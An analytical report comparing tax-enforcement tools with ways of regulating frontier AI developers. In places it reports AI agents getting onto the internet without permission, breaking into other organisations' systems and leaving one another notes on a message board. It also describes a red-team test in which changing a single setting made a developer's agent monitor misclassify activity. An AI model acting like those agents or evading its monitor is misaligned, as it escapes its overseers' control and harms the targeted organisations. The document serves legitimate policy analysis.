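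The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, about a two-hundredth of what Kokotajlo risked. Employees can also sue for damages, so retaliation can cost the company more than the fine. A regulator could give informants a share of any penalty, but 20% of California's $1 million maximum would be $200,000, a tenth of the value of Kokotajlo's shares. Rewards on that scale would help junior staff more than the senior researchers who know most.

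Congress is considering broader protection. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody had broken the law, and a version proposed in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill also covers contractors. Sayidali and colleagues favour this standard because courts have long applied it to government employees without requiring a catastrophe first. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, but the state's general law already protects people who report serious dangers to public health or safety.

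There is no public record yet of how staff have used SB 53. The attorney general must produce an anonymised summary of their reports each year, starting in January 2027.

### Will anybody read the reports?

California's Office of Emergency Services is legally required to review incident reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review reports from the public. If the aim is to learn what developers leave out, these priorities should be reversed. Fischer and Presta point out in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that companies now decide how, when and what to report after an AI breakout.

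California will have to sort the incident reports it receives, because a public form will attract mistakes, grudges and complaints about chatbots. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) treats this sorting as one of the early decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. One of the people who worked on the study has since joined the emergency office, a small but encouraging sign that the state is hiring people who know the subject.

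A good way to sort reports is to look for two that agree. Suppose one tip in ten is sound, and a second, unconnected person reports the same problem in 30% of the sound cases but only 3% of the unfounded ones. A tip with a second report then has about a 53% chance of being sound, so an official should read it first.

Checking a developer's incident reports against warnings from its staff only works if someone can see both. Under California's SB 53, developers report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, while staff take their warnings to the attorney general. LawAI urges the two agencies to work closely. They could start with a shared database that the people handling cases are allowed to search.

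## Judging by results, and rules that need less information

A tax authority that can't find an informant can also wait. If a group sells a patent to an affiliate for very little and the patent then earns a lot, the profit will eventually appear in the group's accounts. Governments use these later profits to check the original price. They have also written simpler rules that require less of the company's information.

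### The OECD's use of hindsight

The OECD has special rules for hard-to-value intangibles, which have no reliable comparable sales and whose future income was highly uncertain when the group transferred them. If the actual income is much higher or lower than the forecast behind the price, the OECD's *Guidance for Tax Administrations* (2018) lets the tax authority treat the gap as presumptive evidence that the forecast was wrong. The company can rebut the presumption by showing that its forecast was reliable given what it could have known at the time.

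In the OECD's main example, a company sells an affiliate the patent on a partly tested drug for 700. The company bases the price on a forecast that sales will start in Year 6 and never exceed 1,000 a year, which auditors would have had little way to check at the time. The trials then finish early, and sales start in Year 3. The company can't show that it had considered an early start, or that nobody could have foreseen one. The tax authority decides that the price should have been 1,000 and taxes the company on the 300 difference.

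The authority has to estimate what a sensible forecaster would have expected the drug to earn at the time, including the chance of failure, and may not simply use what it earned. Suppose a drug has a 20% chance of earning 500 and otherwise earns nothing, so a fair price is 100. If it succeeds, an auditor who revalued it at 500 would be taxing luck. The auditor should ask whether 20% was an honest estimate, and one success is weak evidence about that.

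Several exemptions limit the approach:

- The corrected price differs from the original by no more than 20%. If the drug in the example should have cost 800, the authority would have to accept 700.
- A bilateral or multilateral advance pricing agreement covers the transfer.
- The company provides its original forecasts and shows that the gap came from unforeseeable events, or from chance when it had judged the odds properly.
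- The intangible has earned money from outsiders for five years, and the results stayed within 20% of the forecast.

Hindsight still requires information, but the audited group, rather than the auditor, now suffers when it is missing. Under this approach, a group that never made a careful forecast has nothing to defend itself with, whereas previously the auditor would have had nothing to examine. Hickman (2017), in *Public comments received on the Implementation Guidance on Hard to Value Intangibles*, adds that later results may be the only independent information an authority has.

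The approach can be unfair to companies, because the seller's country has no reason to reopen the failures. Suppose a group sells ten risky patents at fair prices, and eight fail while two do very well. If auditors challenge only the two successes, and the group can't prove what the odds were, it will pay too much tax overall. Audits can also come too late, because some drugs reach the market only after the legal deadline for an audit has passed. The OECD leaves governments free to extend the deadline or to make companies report such transfers promptly.

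### The American periodic adjustment

United States tax law goes further, requiring the income from transferring an intangible to be "commensurate with the income attributable to the intangible". The IRS can therefore make a periodic adjustment, raising the payment in later years if the intangible does unexpectedly well. International Tax Review's *The OECD hard-to-value intangible guidance* notes that the American rules apply to all transfers of intangible rights, not only the hard-to-value ones.

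Many American technology groups use cost-sharing arrangements, in which affiliates split the cost of developing a technology and each owns the rights in its own part of the world. The IRS tests these arrangements mostly by arithmetic. It divides an affiliate's profits by the amount the affiliate has invested in the arrangement, after discounting both to the starting date, and normally makes no periodic adjustment if the result is between about 0.67 and 1.5. If an affiliate invested 100 and earned 240, the ratio is 2.4, so the IRS may demand a higher payment. The IRS doesn't have to prove that the 240 was foreseeable, though the company may avoid the adjustment by showing that an extraordinary event caused it.

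This relies much less on the company's private knowledge than the OECD approach does. It is also further from the arm's-length principle as most people understand it, because unrelated sellers usually can't ask for more money just because the buyer did well.

### Facebook's $6.3 billion valuation

In September 2010 Facebook, now Meta, made a cost-sharing arrangement with its Irish subsidiary. The subsidiary received the rights to Facebook's technology, user relationships and brand everywhere except the United States and Canada, and agreed to pay for them over several years. Facebook, the Internal Revenue Service and the US Tax Court valued those rights very differently.

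| Valuation | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Facebook, for its 2010 taxes | 6.3 |
| IRS, in its 2016 notice | 13.88 |
| IRS, shortly before the trial in 2020 | 21.15 |
| IRS, after the trial | 19.945 |
| Tax Court, May 2025 | 7.786 |

The IRS had Facebook's internal projections and several years to study them, but its own figures still differed by more than $7 billion.

In *Facebook, Inc. & Subsidiaries v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2025), Judge Cary Douglas Pugh of the U.S. Tax Court upheld the regulations and the IRS's basic method, a discounted forecast of the income from the rights, but found that the IRS had used the wrong inputs. Miller & Chevalier's *Tax Court Issues Split Ruling in Facebook* explains that the court removed projected revenue from sources that were still only aspirations and allowed the Irish subsidiary a higher return for selling advertisements.

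The court also adopted the 17.7% discount rate from Facebook's own documentation, according to EY's *Tax Court rules for first time that income method is valid* (2025). That rate was higher than the one the IRS had used, so it lowered the valuation. The final value was about 24% above Facebook's and 61% below what the IRS had asked for after the trial.

Both sides agreed that the court should judge what Facebook could reasonably have expected in 2010, and use later events only as a check. Facebook pointed to its later struggles to build a mobile app as proof that the risks it had feared were real. The IRS objected, calling these "supposed hiccups" on the way to becoming one of the world's most valuable companies. The judge admitted the evidence but warned that it would matter less the further it was from 2010. Hindsight evidence can evidently support either side, depending on which years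 a party chooses.

The ruling didn't settle the value. Bloomberg Tax's *Facebook, IRS Remain at Loggerheads in Transfer Pricing Dispute* (2025) reports that in August 2025 Facebook read the ruling as requiring a value of about $7.79 billion, while the IRS calculated $8.24 billion. When Meta published its accounts for the quarter to March 2026, the court had not entered a final decision, and it doesn't appear to have done so since. Either side can appeal once it does.

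### The second claim against Meta

The IRS's first bill, for 2010 alone, was only $1.73 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Facebook Mostly Loses on Intangibles Valuation in Tax Court*, but the valuation also determined the payments in later years. In September 2025 the IRS demanded far more for 2017 to 2019, this time relying on periodic adjustments. University of Miami Business Law Review's *Meta v. IRS* puts the claim at $15.89 billion in tax and $58 million in penalties.

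The first ruling had left room for this. Facebook had argued that the IRS couldn't adjust the original price because the subsidiary's return was inside the permitted range. The court answered that the range only limits periodic adjustments and doesn't protect the original price. *Facebook Decision Enables IRS to Seek CWI Enforcement Against Meta* (Curtis, Avi-Yonah and Chamberlain, 2025) warned that Meta's victory could be Pyrrhic, because the IRS could still pursue a periodic adjustment. An extract in TaxProf Blog's *Facebook Decision Enables IRS to Seek Commensurate With Income Enforcement Against Meta* (2025) points out that Facebook's foreign profit was less than its American profit in 2016 but about four times its American profit in 2019. It recommends that the IRS ask the company for its own calculations of the return and check them.

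Meta challenged the claim in December 2025, arguing that the first case had already settled the matter (TaxProf Blog, *Meta Contests $16 Billion in Deficiencies in U.S. Tax Court*, 2025). It has since called the claim a "do-over" (Law360, *Meta Says IRS Seeks 'Do-Over' Of Facebook Case*). Meta also says that the claim ignores offsets that would reduce the bill. The IRS replies that the first opinion doesn't prevent adjustments based on what happened over the life of the arrangement (Moses, *IRS Says Meta Pricing Adjustments Not Barred By Prior Ruling*, 2026). In September 2026, the IRS asked the court to uphold the regulations (Law360, *IRS Defends Regs In Meta's Fight Against $16B Tax Bill*). The court doesn't appear to have ruled by early December.

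Meta's complaint is understandable, since both cases concern the same rights. But the first was about what Facebook should have expected in 2010, and deciding that took a long trial and many experts. The second depends much more on what the Irish subsidiary actually earned. If the IRS wins, it will have avoided much of its information problem, though the bill for 2017 will have arrived eight years late.

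### Fixed margins and safe harbours

Waiting for results is slow, so governments also use rules that replace a difficult estimate with a simple number. Each rule saves the auditor some work but loses some accuracy.

| Rule | What the auditor no longer needs | What the rule gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour for routine services | Prices of similar services | Services worth more or less than the standard markup |
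| Brazil's former fixed margins | Profit margins of comparable companies | Companies with unusual margins |
| Amount B | Comparable distributors | Differences between distributors in the same category |
| Formula apportionment | All prices within the group | Profit from anything the formula leaves out |
| Global minimum tax | The right price, for the purpose of setting a floor | Which country should receive the profit |

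A safe harbour is a simple condition that a company can meet to avoid a full examination. For instance, the OECD lets groups charge cost plus 5% for routine services, such as payroll, without looking for comparable prices. The auditor still has to check the costs and decide whether the service is routine. An optional safe harbour also tends to reduce tax revenue. Suppose two groups provide these services from a high-tax country, and the right markup is 3% for the first and 10% for the second. The first will prove that 3% is right, and the second will use the 5% safe harbour.

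Brazil made fixed margins compulsory. Until it began to change its system in 2023, a company that imported goods from an affiliate and resold them for 100 could generally deduct at most 80, 70 or 60 as their cost, depending on the industry. An auditor needed little more than the resale price and the list of industries. But a distributor in the 20% category that earned a margin of only 10% paid tax on 10 it hadn't earned, and the exporting country could tax that 10 too. A distributor in the same category with a real margin of 35% could legally shift 15 abroad.

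Brazil also capped royalty deductions at between 1% and 5% of sales. In the royalty example, the company in country A sells goods for 900, so a 5% cap would have allowed a royalty of 45. That is above the correct 30, but the cap would have stopped most of the overcharge without anyone having to value the patent. Brazil has since adopted the arm's-length principle, which became compulsory there in 2024.

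Amount B is the OECD's newer and more cautious version of a fixed margin. Since 2025, governments have been able to use it for companies that simply buy goods from an affiliate and resell them wholesale. The auditor looks up the distributor's profit in a table, where it ranges from 1.5% to 5.5% of sales depending on the industry and on how much the distributor spends and owns. This could help a small tax authority that has no local companies to compare with. But it doesn't cover the hardest cases, because distributors with valuable intangibles of their own don't qualify.

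### Dividing profit by formula

Under formula apportionment, governments add up the group's worldwide profit and divide it according to things they can count, such as sales, staff and assets, so prices within the group don't matter. American states and Canadian provinces already divide companies' profits this way.

Suppose countries A and B gave equal weight to sales to outsiders, employees and tangible assets. In the example group, A has all the sales and more than 99% of the employees and assets. A would therefore tax about €99.8 million of the €100 million profit, whatever royalty the group charged.

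Supporters of the formula argue that asking what unrelated companies would have agreed makes little sense for a multinational, which may earn more because its parts are not independent. They also point out that a formula is harder to manipulate. The example group saves €10 million a year by overcharging for the patent, which takes only a new contract. Under the formula, it would save about €0.7 million by moving 200 employees from A to B.

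OECD governments have long rejected formula apportionment, and their objections have some merit. The formula gives B almost nothing for the patent, even though unrelated companies would have paid €30 million to use it. If scientists in B had invented the product, B could reasonably call this unfair. Adding patents to the formula would bring back the problem of valuing them. A formula can also lead a company to move jobs just to save tax.

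The biggest difficulty is getting governments to agree on a formula. Countries with many customers prefer to count sales, while those with factories prefer to count staff and assets. If each used the formula that suited it, they could together tax more than 100% of a group's profit. They would also need common accounting rules and a way to trust one another's figures. Supporters seem right that auditors would need to know less, but that doesn't help much until governments agree.

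### The minimum tax and its American exception

The 15% global minimum tax makes it less profitable to manipulate transfer prices, without adjusting the prices themselves. Officials compare a group's profit with its tax in each country, and if the rate is below 15%, some government collects the difference. The calculation is complicated, but it doesn't require anyone to value a patent.

The minimum tax halves the example group's gain from overcharging, from 10 to 5, but it doesn't return the profit to country A. With a royalty of 80, A still collects only 5. The extra 8 in tax goes to B or to another country entitled to collect the top-up.

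The January 2026 deal exempts American groups from the international backstop taxes because the United States has its own minimum taxes. The American taxes largely combine a group's foreign profits, so high tax in one country can make up for low tax in another. The US government can also relax these taxes. In February 2026, the Treasury changed how one of them treats research costs, which gave Meta an $8.03 billion tax benefit in one quarter, about half of a charge it had recorded the year before. So two groups with the same profits in the same countries can owe different amounts depending on where they are headquartered.

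### Scoring a developer's forecasts

An AI regulator could use hindsight too. Before a developer started using a new model internally, it would file estimates of how likely certain events were over the next six months, such as an agent getting onto the internet without permission. Officials would later compare these forecasts with what happened.

A common way to score a forecast is to subtract it from the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and square the result. Lower scores are better. A developer that believes the risk is 10%, and says so, can expect an average score of 0.090. If it says 1% instead, it can expect 0.098. Honesty improves the score only slightly, so the regulator would have to attach something valuable to a better score, such as a faster review.

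A presumption might be more useful. Suppose a developer files 50 forecasts, each giving an event a 2% chance, and four of the events happen. If the forecasts were right and the events were independent, the chance of four or more happening would be less than 2%. The regulator could presume that the developer underestimates its risks, and require stronger safeguards until the developer showed otherwise. That would be hard for a developer that hadn't recorded the reasons for its forecasts, so developers would have an incentive to run tests and write forecasts that they might otherwise avoid.

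Scoring would work only for fairly common events. Suppose a developer puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000, when it is really 1 in 100. Ten years without a disaster would be 99% likely if the developer were right and 90% likely if it were wrong, so officials would learn almost nothing from them. Early results may also mislead. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model of AI regulation, the harm from an early release is only a rough guide to the lasting harm.

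### Can the regulator see the results?

Companies want investors to see large profits, which is one reason tax authorities can judge by later results. A developer has no such reason to reveal its incidents, and a regulator that judged it by them would rate it better if it noticed fewer. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) similarly worry, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, that laws applying only to models with known dangerous properties would discourage developers from looking for those properties.

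The regulator could score forecasts mainly on events that outsiders can confirm, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. But this would leave out warning signs that only the developer can see, like the notes OpenAI's agents left one another in May. It would also help to treat an incident much more leniently if the developer reported it than if somebody else found it first.

### Making developers pay for harm

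Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its model causes, even if the developer was careful. Nobody has to judge its precautions, but a court still has to establish what the harm was and which model caused it.

This works badly if the harm is larger than the developer can pay for. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage, and a $50 million safeguard would prevent it. The safeguard is worth buying, because the expected damage is $100 million. But a developer with only $2 billion to lose expects to pay $20 million, so it would save money by taking the risk. The IRS can be fairly confident of collecting from Meta, which had $81 billion in cash and securities in March 2026, but a start-up that owed damages might go bankrupt.

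Governments could require developers to carry insurance, which would make more money available to victims, though money can't repair some harm. To set a premium, the insurer would need to know how dangerous the model was, so it would face much the same information problem as the regulator.

### Do simple thresholds track risk?

With a threshold based on training computation, a regulator can decide whether the law covers a model without first judging how dangerous it is. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that this measure is becoming less useful. In 2024, OpenAI's small model o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly fell below the threshold in California's SB 1047. Hundreds of small models working together might be more dangerous than one large model above the threshold.

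Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that states could count the computation differently. For example, if only one state included failed training runs, the same model could be above the threshold there and below it elsewhere.

They suggest covering companies instead, for example those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company's spending changes more slowly than its technology and is easier for legislators to follow. California and New York have moved partly in this direction by adopting a revenue threshold of $500 million. Spending would be the better measure for a new developer that has raised billions and sells nothing. But either threshold would miss a small company that made a freely available model more dangerous at little cost.

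The threshold could therefore work as a presumption, like the OECD's approach to hindsight. Companies above it would have the full duties automatically, and the regulator could extend them to a smaller company if a test or an incident suggested that its model was dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan's company threshold would also help with internal models, because the regulator wouldn't have to prove anything about a particular model before asking which models the company was using internally.

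### Fixed prohibitions and minimum safeguards

Enforcing a fixed prohibition can take even less information. A regulator could, for example, ban hacking tests on any computer with a physical connection to the outside world. An inspector would only have to check the connections, not assess the model. If OpenAI had followed such a rule, its agents could not have reached Hugging Face. A ban on giving agents internet access would have been weaker, since OpenAI never meant them to have it. The stricter rule would also make many harmless tests slower and more expensive, much as Brazil's margins overtaxed some honest distributors.

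The closest equivalent to a minimum tax would be a set of safeguards that every large developer had to use, even if it rated its own model as low-risk. These might include strong security and constant monitoring of agents. A developer would then gain less by understating its model's risk. In the earlier deterrence example, hiding a problem was worth 100 and the fine was 40, so the chance of discovery had to exceed 71% to deter a developer from hiding it. If the required safeguards cut the gain to 50, a 56% chance would be enough.

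Countries would have to apply these minimum safeguards without a national exemption like the one in the tax deal. The global minimum tax still covers many multinationals without American groups, but exempting American companies from the AI safeguards would leave out most of the leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

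## How far the comparison between tax and AI holds

Anyone who recommends a tax tool for AI relies on an argument by analogy. Written out, it goes like this:

1. AI regulators lack the same kinds of information as tax authorities.
2. AI developers have the same reasons as multinationals to hide or reveal it.
3. AI regulators have much the same powers as tax authorities.
4. Therefore, what worked or failed for tax authorities will do the same for AI regulators.

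Applying the tax results to AI also assumes that these similarities explain those results. Chile's documentation rules probably did little because companies added advisers faster than the tax authority added auditors. An AI regulator with fewer experts than the developers therefore has reason to worry. If the rules had failed because of a quirk of Chilean court procedure, their failure would matter much less for AI.

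### Measuring tax and measuring risk

The first premise is mostly true. Tax and AI regulators both face hidden facts, hidden conduct and gaps in skill, though AI firms are more often missing the information themselves. Hadfield (2026) explains in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* why outsiders can't easily supply the missing knowledge. Researchers can buy a car or a medical device, take it apart and test it, but they can't reproduce the largest AI models and experiment with how developers train them. The people who might know the answers work for the developers and have promised confidentiality.

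Outsiders can test how a released model behaves, as peralice did with Claude Fable 5.2. AI regulators therefore have a source of evidence that tax authorities lack, since nobody outside a multinational can run an experiment on its royalty payments. This evidence isn't available for internal models.

The comparison between tax and AI is weakest on measurement, because tax law defines what auditors are looking for, even when they can't find it. The valuations of Facebook's technology differed by billions of dollars, but they were all estimates of the same thing, and a court could settle on one.

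"Risk" has no such definition. Suppose one model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $1 billion in damage, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $1 trillion. The expected damage is $10 million in both cases. Many people would consider the second model worse, but there is no statutory rule for deciding whether they are right. Experts also disagree about the probabilities. Hadfield points out that Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton want governments to act immediately against existential risks from AI, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, finds these concerns ridiculous.

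One response is to regulate something countable. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes capping the total computing power used for high-stakes training and letting developers trade permits for it. But the same amount of computing can produce a harmless model or a dangerous one, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it.

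Christoph accepts this, and would have independent evaluators adjust the number of permits each developer needs. If a good evaluation halved the requirement and a bad one doubled it, the evaluators' judgement could change a developer's bill by a factor of four, and the regulator would again have to judge risk.

The lack of a measure makes it hard to tell whether any of the tools has worked. Researchers could test whether Chile's reform worked by looking at payments to affiliates. An AI regulator could do something similar only for narrower outcomes that a law can define, such as whether an agent got onto the internet without permission.

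### Developers also fear accidents

Unlike a transfer price, an AI model can hurt the company that made it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI wrote that it had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because it was so good at finding hidden software flaws, according to Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*. Anthropic instead gave it to a small group of vetted companies for defensive work. Few multinationals, if any, seem to have lowered their own royalties out of similar caution.

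So the second premise is somewhat too pessimistic about AI. But although fear of accidents gives a developer a reason to find flaws, it doesn't guarantee that the developer will find them, or necessarily give it a reason to report them. Anthropic has disclosed that in three incidents that it didn't notice at first, its models got online through badly configured tests and broke into the systems of three organisations. One of Meta's models also broke into another company's systems during a test. Both companies presumably wanted to avoid such incidents.

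Tax and AI also differ in what matters to customers. Few people who buy software care what royalty the seller pays its Irish affiliate, but a hospital that buys an AI model has good reason to care whether the model is safe. Brundage and colleagues want governments to use their buying power to require audits, especially for health and defence, and insurance that explicitly covers AI risks.

Hadfield would go further and penalise companies that buy an unregistered model, much as employers face penalties if they fail to check that a worker may legally work. The government could then halt a model's sales quickly by suspending its registration. Thousands of buyers would help enforce the rules, which no tax authority can arrange for transfer prices. But buyers can only refuse models that a developer is trying to sell, so they have little influence over its internal models.

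### Powers and leverage

The third premise looks sound on paper, at least for the EU's AI Office, but the office has had its powers for only four months, and developers will probably contest its first difficult demand. Microsoft resisted a tax summons for more than five years, even though courts had spent decades settling what tax authorities may demand.

AI regulators also lack some of the basic records that tax authorities have. Hadfield notes that early states made official maps of land and registers of names to know whom to tax. New York is only now setting up a register of large AI developers, which will list companies rather than models.

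Small countries also face the risk that a developer will delay a release there or skip it. Tax alone seldom drives a company out of a profitable market, since a 25% tax on profit leaves the company with 75% of it, but complying with a safety rule can cost more than the market is worth. Suppose a developer earns $200 million a year in a small country and $10 billion in the EU, and meeting a new rule would cost $500 million. It would probably comply in the EU and stay out of the small country.

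The small country would do better to copy the EU's rule, which the developer has already paid to meet. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, laws can also influence foreign companies indirectly, for instance by setting an example of good practice.

The small number of frontier developers helps AI regulators. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve could assign 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank groups. At that staffing level, the AI Office's safety team of 38 could cover only two developers, but covering six would take about 100 people, which is realistic for the EU. The drawback is that regulators have fewer companies to compare. Tax officials can spot unusual figures by comparing a company with hundreds of others, while an AI regulator may have only four or five, which may all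 be making the same mistake.

### Late corrections

Even if all three premises were true, a tool that works for tax could fail for AI, because tax authorities can find an underpayment years later and still recover the money. In the royalty example, country A was owed another 12.5. If its auditors discover this after five years and charge 5% interest a year, they collect about 16, so the government loses little. The delay can still hurt a poor country that needed the money at the time.

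Nothing similar would repair a death or retrieve a dangerous model after thieves had copied it. Bommasani and colleagues warn of severe and "in some cases, potentially irreversible harms" from AI, though they note that experts disagree about how likely these harms are. Many AI harms are reversible. A company can rebuild a hacked server, for example. But a regulator can't know in advance which kind of harm it will face, so it should value a tool that finds problems early more than it would based on the tax record alone.

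The speed of AI development makes this worse. The IRS and Microsoft are still arguing about profits from 2004. If a developer replaced its best model every four months, a ten-year case would span 30 models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. The comparison is apt, though Amodei runs Anthropic and so helps set the pace that governments can't match.

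Regulators can adapt by investigating things that change more slowly than models do, such as who at the company can stop a test. Because AI changes quickly, they might also learn within months that developers had found a way around a new rule, whereas Bustos and colleagues needed years of data to see that Chile's reform had not worked.

### Supervision in nuclear power and banking

Some researchers would model AI regulation on other industries, where officials don't wait for a yearly return. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, argues for supervision like that of banks. Under this proposal, the law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model above a threshold, unless the developer accepted supervision. Officials could then read internal documents, interview staff and observe meetings without first opening an investigation. They could give informal advice,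 require changes or delay a launch. Supervision suits a fast-moving technology with some irreversible harms because it tries to change what a company does next, whereas a tax audit examines what the company has already done.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. It is cutting its baseline inspection hours by an estimated 38%, but the residents are staying. Two people can do useful work at a reactor because engineers broadly agree on what a safe reactor looks like, whereas inspectors at an AI developer would have no such agreed standard to apply.

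The best evidence that presence would help with AI comes from a small trial. In March 2026 one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify the agents' activity, which made monitoring much less likely. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. No standard form would have included a question about that setting, and a less expert visitor would probably have missed it.

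Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to stay on site continuously, with the same access as employees who do similar work, and to publish detailed reports at least every three months. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host such evaluators, and Anthropic's offer includes desks, company laptops and ongoing access. There are few qualified evaluators, however. Those who work beside a company's staff for years may also come to share the staff's views, so Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluators' off-site coworkers review the findings.

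The evidence from banking is better because researchers can study many banks. Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a summary of two studies, reports that examiners add information the public doesn't have, and that on-site examinations make their ratings more informative. Supervisors typically identify troubled banks before they fail. Stricter supervisors close more of these banks, sooner and at lower cost to the deposit insurer, but they also make credit harder to get.

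Yet the second-, third- and fourth-largest bank failures in American history, by nominal assets, happened under this system in the spring of 2023. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, Tarullo (2026) examines that question. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), which proposes a similar arrangement for AI, draws a lesson from Switzerland's experience in 2023: officials have to use the powers they hold. A good supervisor uses the mild ones constantly and the harshest very rarely. That takes confidence as well as skill, because an official who isn't sure what a test result means will hesitate to delay a launch worth billions.

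### Reporting in aviation

Aviation authorities learn a great deal from reports by pilots, controllers and mechanics about near misses as well as accidents. *Beyond Training* (2026) considers this a better guide than arms control to overseeing AI models in use, because that use involves huge numbers of small transactions across many providers. It considers the monitoring of bank transactions for money laundering an even closer comparison.

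Reporting requires less skill from the regulator than supervision does, but more from the people who report. A pilot knows that two planes shouldn't pass within 50 metres of each other, but OpenAI's staff saw their agents' message board in June and did not recognise what it meant. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that OpenAI eventually told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) covers a proposal for developers to decide in advance which events they will report, which would leave less to an engineer's judgement.

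| Model | How officials learn about a problem | Skill it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Tax audit | They question the company's files, often years later | Officials can challenge an expert valuation |
| Resident nuclear inspectors | They watch the plant from inside | Officials can apply standards that engineers accept |
| Bank supervision | They read private records and talk to staff continuously | Officials can judge a new situation and dare to intervene |
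| Aviation reporting | People in the industry tell them | Staff recognise a near miss, and officials spot patterns |

Regulators need expertise under all of these models. International nuclear inspectors come closest to doing without it, because much of their work is accounting for physical material. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) responds to critics who call AI intangible by arguing that training it takes hugely expensive equipment and energy. Those physical requirements would help inspectors find a large training run, but not judge the resulting AI model.

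### Does the comparison mislead?

A critic could accept every similarity and still think that tax is a poor guide to regulating AI, because tax authorities can tolerate frequent failures. One that recovers 90% of the tax companies try to avoid has done very well, and its loss is limited to the other 10%. If an AI regulator stops nine dangerous models out of ten, the tenth may do more damage than the other nine would have done together.

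Tax tools also assume that somebody at the company knows the answer or could have worked it out. If nobody at an AI developer can, even an excellent system of reports, files and audits could give officials only well-documented guesses, and the public might believe that somebody had the danger under control. On this view, regulators should copy drug approval instead of tax, since a drug company has to produce evidence from trials before it can sell a drug.

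Much of this is right, and it is a good reason not to adopt a tool just because it raised revenue. But a loose comparison can still be useful. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology and found that the differences between the two were often informative, because they helped show what wouldn't work.

Failures in tax should carry over to AI better than successes, because tax authorities had a legal definition of what they were looking for, established powers and years to correct their mistakes. If a tool failed them, an AI regulator without those advantages shouldn't expect it to work better. The exceptions are failures caused by the volume of records. The IRS couldn't match many of the records that foreign banks sent it, but a regulator with six developers could match theirs by hand.

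Tax also offers better evidence than most other fields that could be compared with AI. Hatz notes that the history of nuclear weapons is a single case, so we can't see what would have happened otherwise. Tax researchers have been able to use random audits and reporting thresholds, and to compare thousands of firms.

An approval system like the one for drugs would still leave an AI regulator with the tax auditor's problem of judging evidence supplied by the company under review. Drug companies usually run their own trials, and officials have to decide whether those trials tested the right thing. If a developer had to prove a model safe before using it, the proof would still consist mostly of the developer's own tests, and the regulator would need staff who could find any flaws in them.
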